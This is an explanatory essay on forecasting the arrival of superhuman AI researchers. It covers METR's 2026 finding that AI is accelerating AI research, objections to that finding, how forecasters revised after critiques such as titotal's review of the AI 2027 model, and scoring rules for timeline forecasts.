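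#### Why doubled progress needs far more than doubled labour

A factor of two may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it implies a far larger effect on the researchers themselves. (Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the study.)

AI improves because companies train models with more computing power and because better methods get more out of each chip. If the two contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for AI to improve twice as fast. If methods contribute twice as much as computing power, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Because METR's figure was uncertain and AI was not the only cause, Cotra used a range of two to three.

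Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows only with the square root of the researchers' speed, so a two- to threefold gain needs researchers to work four to nine times faster. New ideas also get harder to find as the easier ones run out, which now happens sooner. Cotra therefore roughly estimated a speed-up of about tenfold for October 2026. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had put it at about twelvefold.

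#### The forecast after filtering

Lifland and colleagues needed only the acceleration due to AI, which they estimated at 1.7 times the historical pace. (Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's main estimate gives about the same number.) By their estimate, that put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even on Kokotajlo's model curve from August, that result had less than a 4% chance.

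The group then made several forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In one, it kept the August model and its input distributions but used only the runs that matched an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 that November. The others were simple extrapolations.

| Method | Even odds of SAR, or date of arrival |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's August forecast, before the new evidence | End of 2028 |
| Extrapolating how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
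| Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's effect on research per point of test score | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| August model, filtered | February 2027 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. In most of the surviving runs, AI already has better research taste in September 2026 than the simple extrapolation assumes, and in the median run it matches a median researcher. The model also includes the further speed-up from automation, which the simple methods mostly leave out. When the group also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later again, because runs that fit both figures were accelerating less steeply.

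On 10 November all the forecasters in the group said SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down by much. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The METR report was the largest single influence on these numbers.

### Should a surprise move the date or reduce trust in the model?

If something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, perhaps its author should stop using the model. Filtering instead assumes that the model is sound and looks for the rare settings under which the event would have been unsurprising. The AI Futures Project published the filtered result and also looked for what had gone wrong in the model, but reached no firm conclusions.

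Suppose a forecaster combines the two responses. Before November, she gives a 70% chance that the model is sound and a 30% chance that it is too slow. If the model is sound, there is a 4% chance that AI is already speeding up progress as much as METR says. She must also judge how likely a report like METR's would be in each case.

| Explanation | Credence before | Chance of such a report | Credence after |
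|---|---|---|---|
| The model is sound, and this is one of its rare fast runs | 2.8% | 50% | 14% |
| The model is sound, and METR's figure is too high | 67.2% | 4% | 27% |
| The model is too slow | 30% | 20% | 59% |

Her trust in the model falls from 70% to 41%. Suppose she gives SAR a 95% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 in the first case, 15% in the second and 50% in the third. Her overall chance of SAR by then rises from 28% to 47%. Her date moves earlier even though she trusts the model less, because the model's most likely fault is that it forecast progress that was too slow.

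The filtered median of February 2027 applies only to the first row, to which she gives 14% credence, so it seems reasonable to treat it as the early edge of the forecast, not its centre. The report itself gives some support for this, since AI that could not yet do the most important research alone doesn't fit well with runs in which it already chooses research directions as well as a median researcher.

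Her result depends most on the 4% in the second row, which is the chance that METR would mistakenly find such a large acceleration. Raising it to 15% lowers her chance of SAR by the end of 2027 from 47% to 33%. The simple extrapolations don't remove this doubt, because nearly all of them use either METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic and could easily all be wrong together.

### Objections to the evidence

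Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely agreed with METR, but within three weeks he changed his mind, and he now thinks people updated too quickly. Two of his objections concern how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

#### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not in computing power for experiments. According to Tadepalli, a model by Greenblatt implies that doubling computing power for experiments above its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times faster, even if AI helped no more than before. He thinks Anthropic must have increased it, because researchers who get more done have more ideas to test, and it would be strange for a company not to give them more chips.

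Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put this into Greenblatt's equation, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If Anthropic increased its computing power for research in step with what AI added to its labour, AI's share of the acceleration would fall from 80% to less than half. With METR's main estimate of 1.9, the acceleration due to AI would be below 1.45 instead of 1.7. The filter would then keep runs that are slower and much more common.

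What counts as "due to AI" is debatable here. If Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments because AI had made them more productive, it wouldn't have done so without AI, and METR's 80% could still be about right. But a company can move chips from other uses to research only until it runs out of chips to move, so part of the acceleration may not continue. A forecaster who extrapolates all of it as if it came from better AI will predict dates that are too early.

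#### How much faster people say they are

Tadepalli also distrusts the staff's own estimates. The twelvefold figure comes from polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, where people answered with emoji. In his explainer he had used a more cautious sevenfold speed-up, which was enough to make overall progress about 1.6 times faster. He later worked out what it would mean. In Greenblatt's equation, losing a share x of computing power cancels a labour speed-up r when

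(1 − x)^0.45 × r^0.55 = 1

If r = 7, x is 91%, so Anthropic would have to prefer losing about nine tenths of its computing power for experiments to losing its best AI. By a similar calculation, it would also have to prefer dismissing 98% of its researchers to losing that AI. Tadepalli suspects that the poll respondents would reject both statements.

OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. By Tadepalli's account, the median answer was to give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same equation, 30% corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times faster. He expects the true effect to be slightly larger.

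The comparison is slightly biased against the higher figure. OpenAI's researchers compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, whereas METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that began in March 2024. The two figures also concern different companies. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 is far too large for these differences to explain easily, and asking what people would give up seems the better question. Tadepalli says he might have claimed a fivefold speed-up, because AI helped him write a review in eight hours that would otherwise have taken a week. However, his work as a whole did not speed up that much.

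This objection weakens Cotra's calculation and the extrapolation from staff reports more than it weakens METR's main finding, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and relied on material that Anthropic then removed. Tadepalli's remaining evidence is that Google DeepMind, which he and others had written off, nearly caught up with its rivals in the autumn of 2026, although its research seemed less automated than Anthropic's. That should have been very difficult if AI assistance now decided who led the field. He admits that the companies' unreleased models may still be further apart.

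#### How surprising was it?

Others thought people should already have known most of what was in the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.) Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Someone who had already updated on Anthropic's figure should have moved less when METR's came out, because the two rest partly on the same internal data. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood of the second report is its probability given the first, and once Anthropic has announced a speed-up of at least 1.5, an outside estimate of about 2 is no longer very improbable in any of the forecaster's scenarios.

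Mowshowitz thinks the updates of November 2026 went in the right direction, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He therefore disagrees with the AI Futures Project by perhaps ten or twenty percentage points about 2027, but much less about whether governments and companies should be ready for that year.

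#### From SAR to TED-AI

The forecasts for TED-AI are also open to Tadepalli's objection that faster AI research is almost no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI. He argues that the METR report shouldn't have changed anyone's opinion of that step, though he doesn't claim to know how long it will take.

The chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 is the chance of SAR by then, multiplied by the chance that TED-AI follows before the year is out. Suppose METR's report raises two forecasters' chance of SAR by the end of 2027 from 25% to 60%. If the first thinks a quick second step has a 70% chance, their figure for TED-AI rises from about 18% to 42%, which is inside the AI Futures Project's range and high enough to treat as an emergency. If the second expects other fields to hold AI back and gives the quick step only 10%, their figure rises from 2.5% to 6%, which is still a small risk in the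 left tail. The odds multiply by about 3.4 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

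## Revising a forecast after criticism

A critic may show, without any new evidence about the world, that a distribution was wrong given what the forecaster knew when publishing it. The forecaster then has reason to look for other mistakes, and has to correct the distribution before using Bayes' rule on new evidence, because the rule carries errors in the old probabilities over into the new ones.

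### Odd shapes

Readers can spot some faults in a forecast from its numbers, without knowing anything about AI. In 2020 the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years and another 40% over the following ten. A reader on the forum LessWrong found this strange and thought the first figure should be much higher. Irpan's forecast implies that the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, averages 0.7% for the first 15 years and 5.7% for the next ten. His previous forecast was even odder, with 40% in a single five-year period.

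Irpan's forecast could be fixed without moving its median, which is 25 years away. A constant 2.7% yearly chance of arrival also reaches 50% after 25 years, but it puts 34% on the first 15 years instead of 10%. A yearly chance that rises gradually would put the 15-year figure between the two.

Another reader plotted Irpan's numbers, and the discussion led to a LessWrong thread where people posted their own curves and commented on one another's. By 1 September 2020, several people had changed their curves, and the average of the curves, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047.

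Ben Pace, who helped set up the thread, first gave a 30% chance that humanity would stop anyone from building AGI alone and then take as long as it needed to make AGI safe. Another user called this wildly optimistic. Pace agreed, and his second forecast gave a combined 15% to that outcome and the collapse of civilisation. He had also put some of the probability he meant for "after 2100" in 2080–2100. One reader had taken the resulting late rise as a prediction that research would stall until new breakthroughs in the 2080s.

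The AI researcher Ethan Perez gave a 25% chance that existing methods would produce AGI between 2024 and 2037. If they didn't, he thought AGI would need breakthroughs, which were equally likely to come in any year of the century. He put 5% on arrival after 2100, then raised this to 15% after feedback, partly to allow for things he hadn't thought of. Tripling the probability of arrival after 2100 moved his median only from about 2049 to about 2054, and lowered his chance of arrival by the end of 2037 from 40% to about 38%.

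Tim Dettmers, who works on the hardware side of deep learning, thought AGI would need quantum computers and would come by about 2037 or not at all. His first curve left out the possibility that it would never come. A friend told him to put that probability after 2100, which corrected the curve without changing what he believed.

An odd shape in a forecast is a fault only if the forecaster has no reason for it, and some people kept shapes that others found suspicious. Perez defended a sharp peak in his curve by arguing that existing methods would either work within about 13 years or run into limits. When someone asked Kokotajlo whether he really thought AGI so unlikely after 2040 if it hadn't come by then, he read a figure of about 30% off his graph and stood by it. He said that by that time progress in chips might have ended or a war might have derailed research.

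Even a clear inconsistency doesn't show which number to change. Readers who noticed that the yearly risk of transformative AI (TAI) dipped after 2026 in Cotra's 2022 forecast suggested different fixes. One wanted to move the 10% point from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, because it seemed less carefully considered than the points for 2030 and 2036. Another kept the date and cut the probability to 5%, which makes the yearly risk rise from 1.3% to 2.7% and then 4.4%. A third warned that making the numbers consistent could discard a real intuition that TAI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2026. Only Cotra could settle this, by going back to the reasons for each number.

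### Considerations left out

One reader of that forecast argued that regulation could delay AI. Governments can easily control chip factories, the reader said, and in 2020 they had shown that they would take drastic action against a large enough threat. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, forecasts that ignored it would look bad in hindsight. But Cotra's 2020 report had stated that it did not model outside events that halt AI research. The reader accepted that a conditional forecast is not misleading if its conditions are stated, although it can still leave out the most important factor.

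In April 2022, Matthew Barnett offered to bet against people with short timelines. That December, in *Updating my AI timelines*, he moved his forecast to earlier dates. He was forecasting the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30% or an event of similar importance occurs, and he tried to include the effect of regulation. The table sorts his main reasons for the update by the kind of change each represents.

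| Reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Language models were better at long chains of reasoning than he had believed | Correction of a mistake about existing AI |
| A model he built gave a median of 2037 | New analysis |
| He thought more about AI speeding up AI research | Neglected consideration |
| He had underestimated the returns to scale, and how soon companies might spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training | Wrong inputs |
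| Almost everyone else was moving to earlier dates | Other people's opinions |

Barnett said the release of ChatGPT shortly before was not the main reason for his revision. He did learn from ChatGPT that the older GPT-3 was stronger than he had thought. He had underestimated it because he had never been good at writing prompts for it. His last reason partly repeats the others if people had changed their forecasts because of the same facts, though he said he had allowed for a bandwagon effect.

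He still thought people underrated regulation, but he cut the delay he expected from it from 20 years to between 3 and 10. Adding the old delay to a median of 2037 would give 2057, while adding the new one would give 2040 to 2047, which is 10 to 17 years earlier. His final median was 2047, and his most likely year was about 2035. Both figures also allowed for unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong.

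Commenters questioned the delay. One argued that a 100% tax on AI chips would add only months, because doubling the price halves the computing power that a given budget buys, and the commenter estimated that effective compute was doubling more than once a year. Barnett was considering harsher measures, and gave a more than 10% chance to controls that would cut the largest developers' effective compute by more than 99%. A cut that size would undo more than 6.6 doublings, or about seven years of growth if effective compute doubles once a year.

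Another commenter thought regulation would slow the use of AI across the economy much more than the development of dangerous AI. Barnett agreed, and said his dates for AGI might be much earlier than those for 30% growth. A forecaster who adds a missing consideration therefore has to estimate separately how much it delays each milestone.

Some omissions affect only part of a curve. A year after the 2020 thread, Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, to 2030, but he gave less probability to 2020–2025. He had become more aware that scaling up AI training takes a lot of software engineering as well as money and, beyond a certain point, new chip factories.

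### Wrong inputs

Cotra's median for TAI moved from 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022. Cotra listed the reasons roughly in order of importance. The first was a lower bar for TAI, since automating AI research would be enough. If AI made that research ten times faster, a system that would have taken human researchers ten more years would take one. The next reason was that the first transformative systems might not need expensive training in how to learn new skills quickly. The new evidence, that deep learning had kept improving and that some test scores had risen faster than forecasters expected, was further down the list. Cotra's odds of TAI by 2036 therefore tripled partly because Cotra had rethought earlier assumptions and partly because of new evidence.

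One item corrected the 2020 report's underestimate of how much computing power a dollar bought that year. Cotra found three errors, by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to about nine.

Readers also thought Cotra was wrong to assume that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a task every 2.5 years. Researchers at OpenAI had measured a halving every 16 months for one kind of image recognition, but Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI because nobody can directly optimise a system that doesn't exist yet. By 2022 one reader had heard of newer estimates closer to a year.

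A simplified calculation shows how much each input matters. It assumes that TAI was 30 years away in 2020, that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, and that spending stays constant. Hardware and algorithms together then provide 0.8 doublings a year, or 24 doublings by 2050.

| Input changed | Years from 2020 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2050 |
| Nine times more computing power per dollar at the start | 26 | 2046 |
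| Algorithms improve twofold every 16 months | 21 | 2041 |
| Algorithms improve twofold every 12 months | 17 | 2037 |
| Nine times more at the start, and every 12 months | 15 | 2035 |

Growth in spending would make all these differences smaller. An almost tenfold error in the starting level matters less than a doubling time that is too long by about a year, because errors in a growth rate compound.

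Kokotajlo changed the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster must be starting from intuition and choosing the inputs afterward. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuition. The critic was still right that the method alone does little to determine the date, but because the two forecasts share a method, anyone can see which inputs make them differ.

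A later comparison found that Cotra's probabilities had risen about fivefold since the 2020 model, from about 5% to 25% for arrival by 2028 and from about 10% to 50% for arrival by 2031 or 2032. This is only a rough guide. The real change could be larger, because the 2020 model forecast when training such a system would become affordable, which comes before anyone builds it. But the new forecast was for an easier milestone, which could make the real change smaller.

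Critics sometimes accept an input but object to how the model uses it. This is a criticism of the model's structure, so changing the inputs can't answer it. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published the "Chinchilla" result, which showed that companies could get better AI from the same computing power by training smaller models on more data. Cotra counted this as a reason to expect TAI later. A reader asked how a more efficient training method could delay TAI, since companies could keep using the old one. Another reader explained that Cotra's model fixes the AI's size by comparison with the human brain, and an AI of that size now seemed to need more data. If the model had fixed the AI's performance instead, the same result would have made the forecast earlier. The first reader replied that fixing the size was surely wrong.

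### A critic takes a model apart

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that pseudonym, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, an unusually detailed criticism of the equations and code that Lifland and Jurkovic had used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered briefly at the time, and the AI Futures Project published a full reply in December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

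#### A date that hardly depends on the starting point

The simpler of the two methods in the April 2025 forecast extended METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. It gave a probability of 40–45% to a faster-than-exponential version, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes t₁ months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, then n doublings take

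t₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If the first doubling of task length takes t₁ = 4.5 months and each later doubling takes d = 0.9 times as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings AI needs. titotal pointed out that, under these assumptions, an AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if that required doing tasks lasting a trillion years.

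The table shows how long AI would take to reach tasks that take a person ten working years, which is Lifland's central estimate of the task length required for a superhuman coder. These times don't account for any help that AI gives to research.

| Task length at the start | Doublings needed | If each takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
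| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

In the last column, a starting value sixty billion times lower delays the forecast arrival date by only eight months. A Reddit user who ran the full simulation with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds got a median of 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

The group replied that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, they must have been harder when AI was worse. By this rule, an AI starting at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 159 years to reach 15 minutes.

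This deals with the nanosecond example, but not with the sensitivity behind it. The 45-month limit depends only on t₁ and d, and the April version treated d as known exactly. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, the limit is 56 months, and if each takes 5% less, it is 90 months. Lifland had made d uncertain in a revision published shortly before the critique. For the December 2025 model he chose a median of 0.92, although his guesses about task difficulty implied 0.93 for the step from hours to weeks and 0.7 for the step from weeks to years.

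The critic also asked what such a curve means in practice. Near its end, AI goes from doing tasks that take 1,000 working years to tasks that take 10,000 in about five weeks, which is too little time to add much computing power or data. The group answered that very long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that masters those skills improves at all such tasks at once.

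It also argues that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on task length, which exponential growth can't reach in finite time. If such an AI is possible, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. But the forecast depends on whether this happens while task lengths are between 15 minutes and a few years, and the group concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end.

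#### A bug found by running the model backwards

The model multiplies the speed of research by a factor that grows as AI improves. With Lifland's inputs, the factor rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. titotal checked the calculation by running it backwards, and found it implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by 3% to 30%. For earlier years, the factor fell below 1, which is impossible if 1 means no help from AI.

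The critic concluded that the equation was bad. The group looked into it and found that the code didn't do what Lifland had meant it to do. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code used the geometric mean of the two factors:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

He had meant to take the geometric mean of the excess over 1, and then add the 1 back:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

At the halfway point, the code had research going at three times normal speed, but Lifland had intended less than twice. Fixing the bug also made the model fit METR's past data much better when its trend bent upwards. The group said this improvement was partly luck, since it had not tested the fit before publishing, and that a test would have exposed the bug.

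#### Faults that changed no numbers

Other complaints were about how the group had described its work. The second method started with the date when AI would reach the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, with an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. But the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The critic at first wrote that the write-up left these dates out, then withdrew the claim and apologised. The group defended using judgement and clarified the text.

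A chart on the *AI 2027* website was also misleading. It showed a smooth curve of task lengths that came from neither of the two forecasting methods, yet members of the group had posted new results next to it as support for their forecast. The group apologised and later found a bug in the chart. Neither problem affected the forecast, because the simulation never used the chart, but readers who compared new results with the curve were not testing the forecast.

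#### What happened to the dates

| Simpler method, with Lifland's inputs | Median for a superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| As published in April 2025 | August 2027 |
| With only the bug fixed | About May 2028 |
| With all corrections and improvements | November 2029 |

The last row includes points from a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own improvements. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Both critics received $500 from a fund for people who found mistakes.

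In June, before making these corrections, Lifland and Kokotajlo had said the criticisms were not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later added a note that the criticisms plausibly would. In July he moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 and said the corrections to the model were the reason.

His forecast moved nearly as far as the model's, which is a little surprising because in April he had already set his date later than the model's, partly to allow for mistakes in the model. When a critic finds one of those mistakes, the forecaster can remove the part of the allowance that covered it, so the final forecast should usually move less than the model's. Moving it just as far makes sense if the discovery also suggests that more mistakes remain than the forecaster had expected.

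The replacement model, in December 2025, delayed the forecast dates by three to five years. Repairs to the old model had already accounted for 27 months of that delay, perhaps half. Lifland and colleagues reported that the dates moved earlier again in 2026.

### Separating corrections from evidence

These cases suggest a procedure:

1. Reproduce the fault with the old inputs.
2. Correct that fault and nothing else, using only what was known when the old curve came out.
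3. Report how far the correction moves the curve.
4. Add any new evidence afterwards, as a separate change.
5. Consider whether the fault makes others likely, and widen the curve if it does.

The first step matters because critics often spot a real problem but mistake its cause. In this case the critic blamed an equation, but the fault was in a line of code that didn't match it. Until they rerun the model, forecasters also misjudge the size of the effect, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did in June.

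The three-input model for the Automated Coder (AC) illustrates why the correction and the evidence need separate entries. Suppose a critic shows that the forecaster misread a survey and that the coding speed-up in August 2026 was 1.5, not 2. A month later, a new survey gives a doubling time of 4 months.

| Change | Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
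| Correction | 1.5 | 5 months | October 2028 |
| New evidence | 1.5 | 4 months | May 2028 |

Correcting the forecaster's mistake moved the date five months later, and evidence that AI was improving faster than expected then moved it five months earlier. Comparing only the first and last dates would hide both changes. Their sizes depend on the order in which they are made. If the forecaster had applied the new evidence first, each change would have been about four months. It is better to make the correction first, because this shows what the forecaster should have said before the evidence arrived.

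#### How much to widen

A typing error in one number is little reason to doubt the rest of a forecast, but a bug that a simple check would have caught suggests that nobody ran the simple checks, so there may be more. Comparing the faults that two critics find independently gives a rough estimate of the total. Suppose the first critic finds six faults, the second finds four, and two faults are on both lists. The second critic found a third of the faults that the first one found, so the second critic's four are probably about a third of all the faults. That makes about twelve in total, and the two critics have found eight of them. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for anyone to see.

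Ana Ruiz, the invented forecaster, gives her model a weight of 80%. If a serious bug led her to cut this to 65%, her probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by the end of 2030 would fall from 38% to 32%. Her probability that TED-AI never arrives would rise from 6% to 10.5%, so her cumulative curve would stay below 90% and no longer have a 90th percentile.

Past errors have made forecasts both too early and too late, so they don't clearly support Ruiz's assumption that if her model is wrong, TED-AI will probably come late. The bug in the April 2025 model made its dates too early, but Cotra's estimate of computing costs made her dates too late. According to the group's reply, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model had errors in some important inputs, and fixing them moves its median from about 2040 to about 2030. Kokotajlo also recalls that Ted Sanders of OpenAI forecast a median cost for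 running transformative AI 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, which Kokotajlo thought far too high. A fault should widen both tails of the distribution unless it clearly biases the dates in one direction.

A forecaster's critics may also be unrepresentative. Cotra noted in 2022 that people had constantly said the dates in the 2020 forecast were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have said the opposite. A forecaster who fixes only reported faults will drift towards the views of the forecast's closest readers. Cotra also saw a pressure to correct too little, because a large revision makes the earlier forecast look less reasonable. Paying critics for each confirmed mistake, whichever way it moves the date, helps with both problems.

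### Why a sound criticism may change little

One argument for the faster-than-exponential trend was that AI companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. OpenAI reportedly held GPT-4 back for seven months, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one. titotal showed that shorter delays are evidence against the trend, because they make progress look faster from outside the companies than it is inside. Lifland agreed and dropped the argument. Yet by December the group thought it should have given the faster trend more than the 45% probability it originally assigned.

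A small revision can be reasonable after a valid criticism, because refuting one argument for a claim removes only the support that argument gave. Suppose a forecast gave the faster trend a 45% probability, and the argument about release dates had multiplied the odds of that trend by 1.2. Without that argument, the probability falls to about 41%. If a superhuman coder has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 on the faster trend and 15% otherwise, the overall chance falls from 31% to 29%. It would fall to 15% if the critic had proved the faster trend impossible, but the critic showed only that the case for it was weak.

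Forecasters whose argument is refuted can usually find another for the same conclusion, and the group developed its main arguments for the faster trend more fully only after the critique. Readers can reasonably give such arguments less weight than ones stated in advance. If a conclusion rests on a single argument and that argument fails, the forecaster should drop the conclusion.

The critique also showed that two quite different curves fit METR's eleven data points almost equally well. One reaches tasks of infinite length by 2030, and the other reaches only tasks of a few months. The group agreed. This is a good reason to widen the distribution, but it doesn't show whether the median should be earlier or later.

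People disagreed more about what to do with a model known to have such faults. The critic thought that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theory or a good fit to data, and that people should choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the challenge but thought the critic demanded too close a match with past data in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critic's technical investigation but found the critic far too confident about the philosophical conclusions.

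Lifland answered that people have to decide anyway. Someone choosing whether to go to law school is assuming something about when AGI will arrive, even if they refuse to name a probability. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't help them choose, because it could mean an equal chance in each of the next thousand years or a serious chance in the next few.

The corrections made no difference to some decisions. Even the corrected model gave a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, so under either version, a government that needs an emergency plan once the chance reaches 10% should have planned to have one ready by then. But a company that would act only if the chance were above 50% would have changed its plans.

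Correcting an error can move a forecast away from the truth if that error was offsetting another one. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, only three months after the date the faulty model had given for a superhuman coder. The bug was still a mistake, because nobody in April 2025 had grounds for thinking that another mistake would cancel it out.

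## Checking a forecaster: scores and the pattern of revisions

Nobody can fully grade a timelines curve until the milestone arrives, but each year that ends without it settles the claim that it would arrive by then. Suppose Khan gave a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2029, Lee gave 5%, and the milestone doesn't arrive by then. The usual penalty is the squared error, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. Khan's penalty is 0.09 and Lee's is 0.0025. The average penalty over many claims is the Brier score, and lower is better.

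Under this rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If Khan believes 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 20% would raise it to 0.22.

Lee is only slightly ahead, because both forecasters thought the milestone probably wouldn't arrive. The likelihood ratio in Lee's favour is 0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now put 58% on Lee's forecast and 42% on Khan's. Until the milestone arrives, the lowest forecast always has the best score, so someone who says 0% every year scores perfectly until the arrival year, when their forecast is completely wrong.

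### Scoring the whole curve

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the milestone arrives in year t, the score is

−ln P(T = t)

If it hasn't arrived by the end of year s, the date is still unknown, but the forecaster did give a probability to its being later than s or never. The score so far is therefore

−ln (1 − F(s))

When the milestone arrives, the first formula replaces the second. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual year, so if the milestone arrives in 2030, a forecaster who was certain of 2031 gets the same infinite penalty as one who was certain of 2090.

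The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes near misses into account. It adds up the squared errors for every date on the curve. With yearly dates, it is

CRPS = sum over t of (F(t) − x(t))²

where x(t) is 0 for years before arrival and 1 from the arrival year onwards. (The continuous version uses an integral.) While the date is unknown, the scorer can add up F(t)² for the years that have passed but has to wait for the rest. The sum also needs an end date. If a forecaster has a never mass of 10% and the milestone arrives, every later year adds at least 0.01, for ever.

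To see how the two scores work, suppose Khan's curve starts at 10% for the end of 2027, rises by 10 points a year to 60% in 2032, and then rises by 5 points a year to 80% in 2036. Lee's curve is at 1%, 3% and 5% for 2027, 2028 and 2029, and then rises by 5 points a year to 40% in 2036. The CRPS here covers only the years through 2036.

| What has happened | Log score, Khan | Log score, Lee | CRPS, Khan | CRPS, Lee |
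|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival by the end of 2029 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.14 so far | 0.004 so far |
| Arrival in 2030 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 1.23 | 4.01 |
| No arrival by the end of 2036 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 3.03 | 0.51 |

Lee leads on both scores at the end of 2029 but loses the lead on both if the milestone arrives in 2030. An interim score is worth publishing only with a reminder that the ranking can reverse.

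### Why one arrival can't show calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the claims they give a 30% probability come true, and likewise for every other probability. A scorer needs about 85 independent 30% claims to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a forecaster whose claims come true 30% of the time from one whose claims come true only 20% of the time.

A timelines curve contains dozens of claims, but a single arrival date settles them all. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, it hadn't arrived by the end of 2027 or 2028 either, so Khan's three penalties are closer to one result than to three. Adding curves for other milestones provides only a little more evidence about the forecaster, because whatever delays the Automated Coder (AC) will probably delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) too.

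A single outcome is weak evidence about which of two forecasters is better, even when they disagree as sharply as Kokotajlo and Erdil. In November 2026, Patel reported that Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20%. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is 50% and a reader initially trusts the two men equally. The reader should then put 71% on Kokotajlo's forecast if the event happens, and 62% on Erdil's if it doesn't.

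### Grading nearer predictions

People often check a forecaster's claims about next year's test scores or revenues as a substitute for checking the arrival forecast itself, because such claims are more numerous and soon settled. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall estimate for 2025 was about 0.65.

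That figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Grouping them into categories first gave 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered a worse guide.

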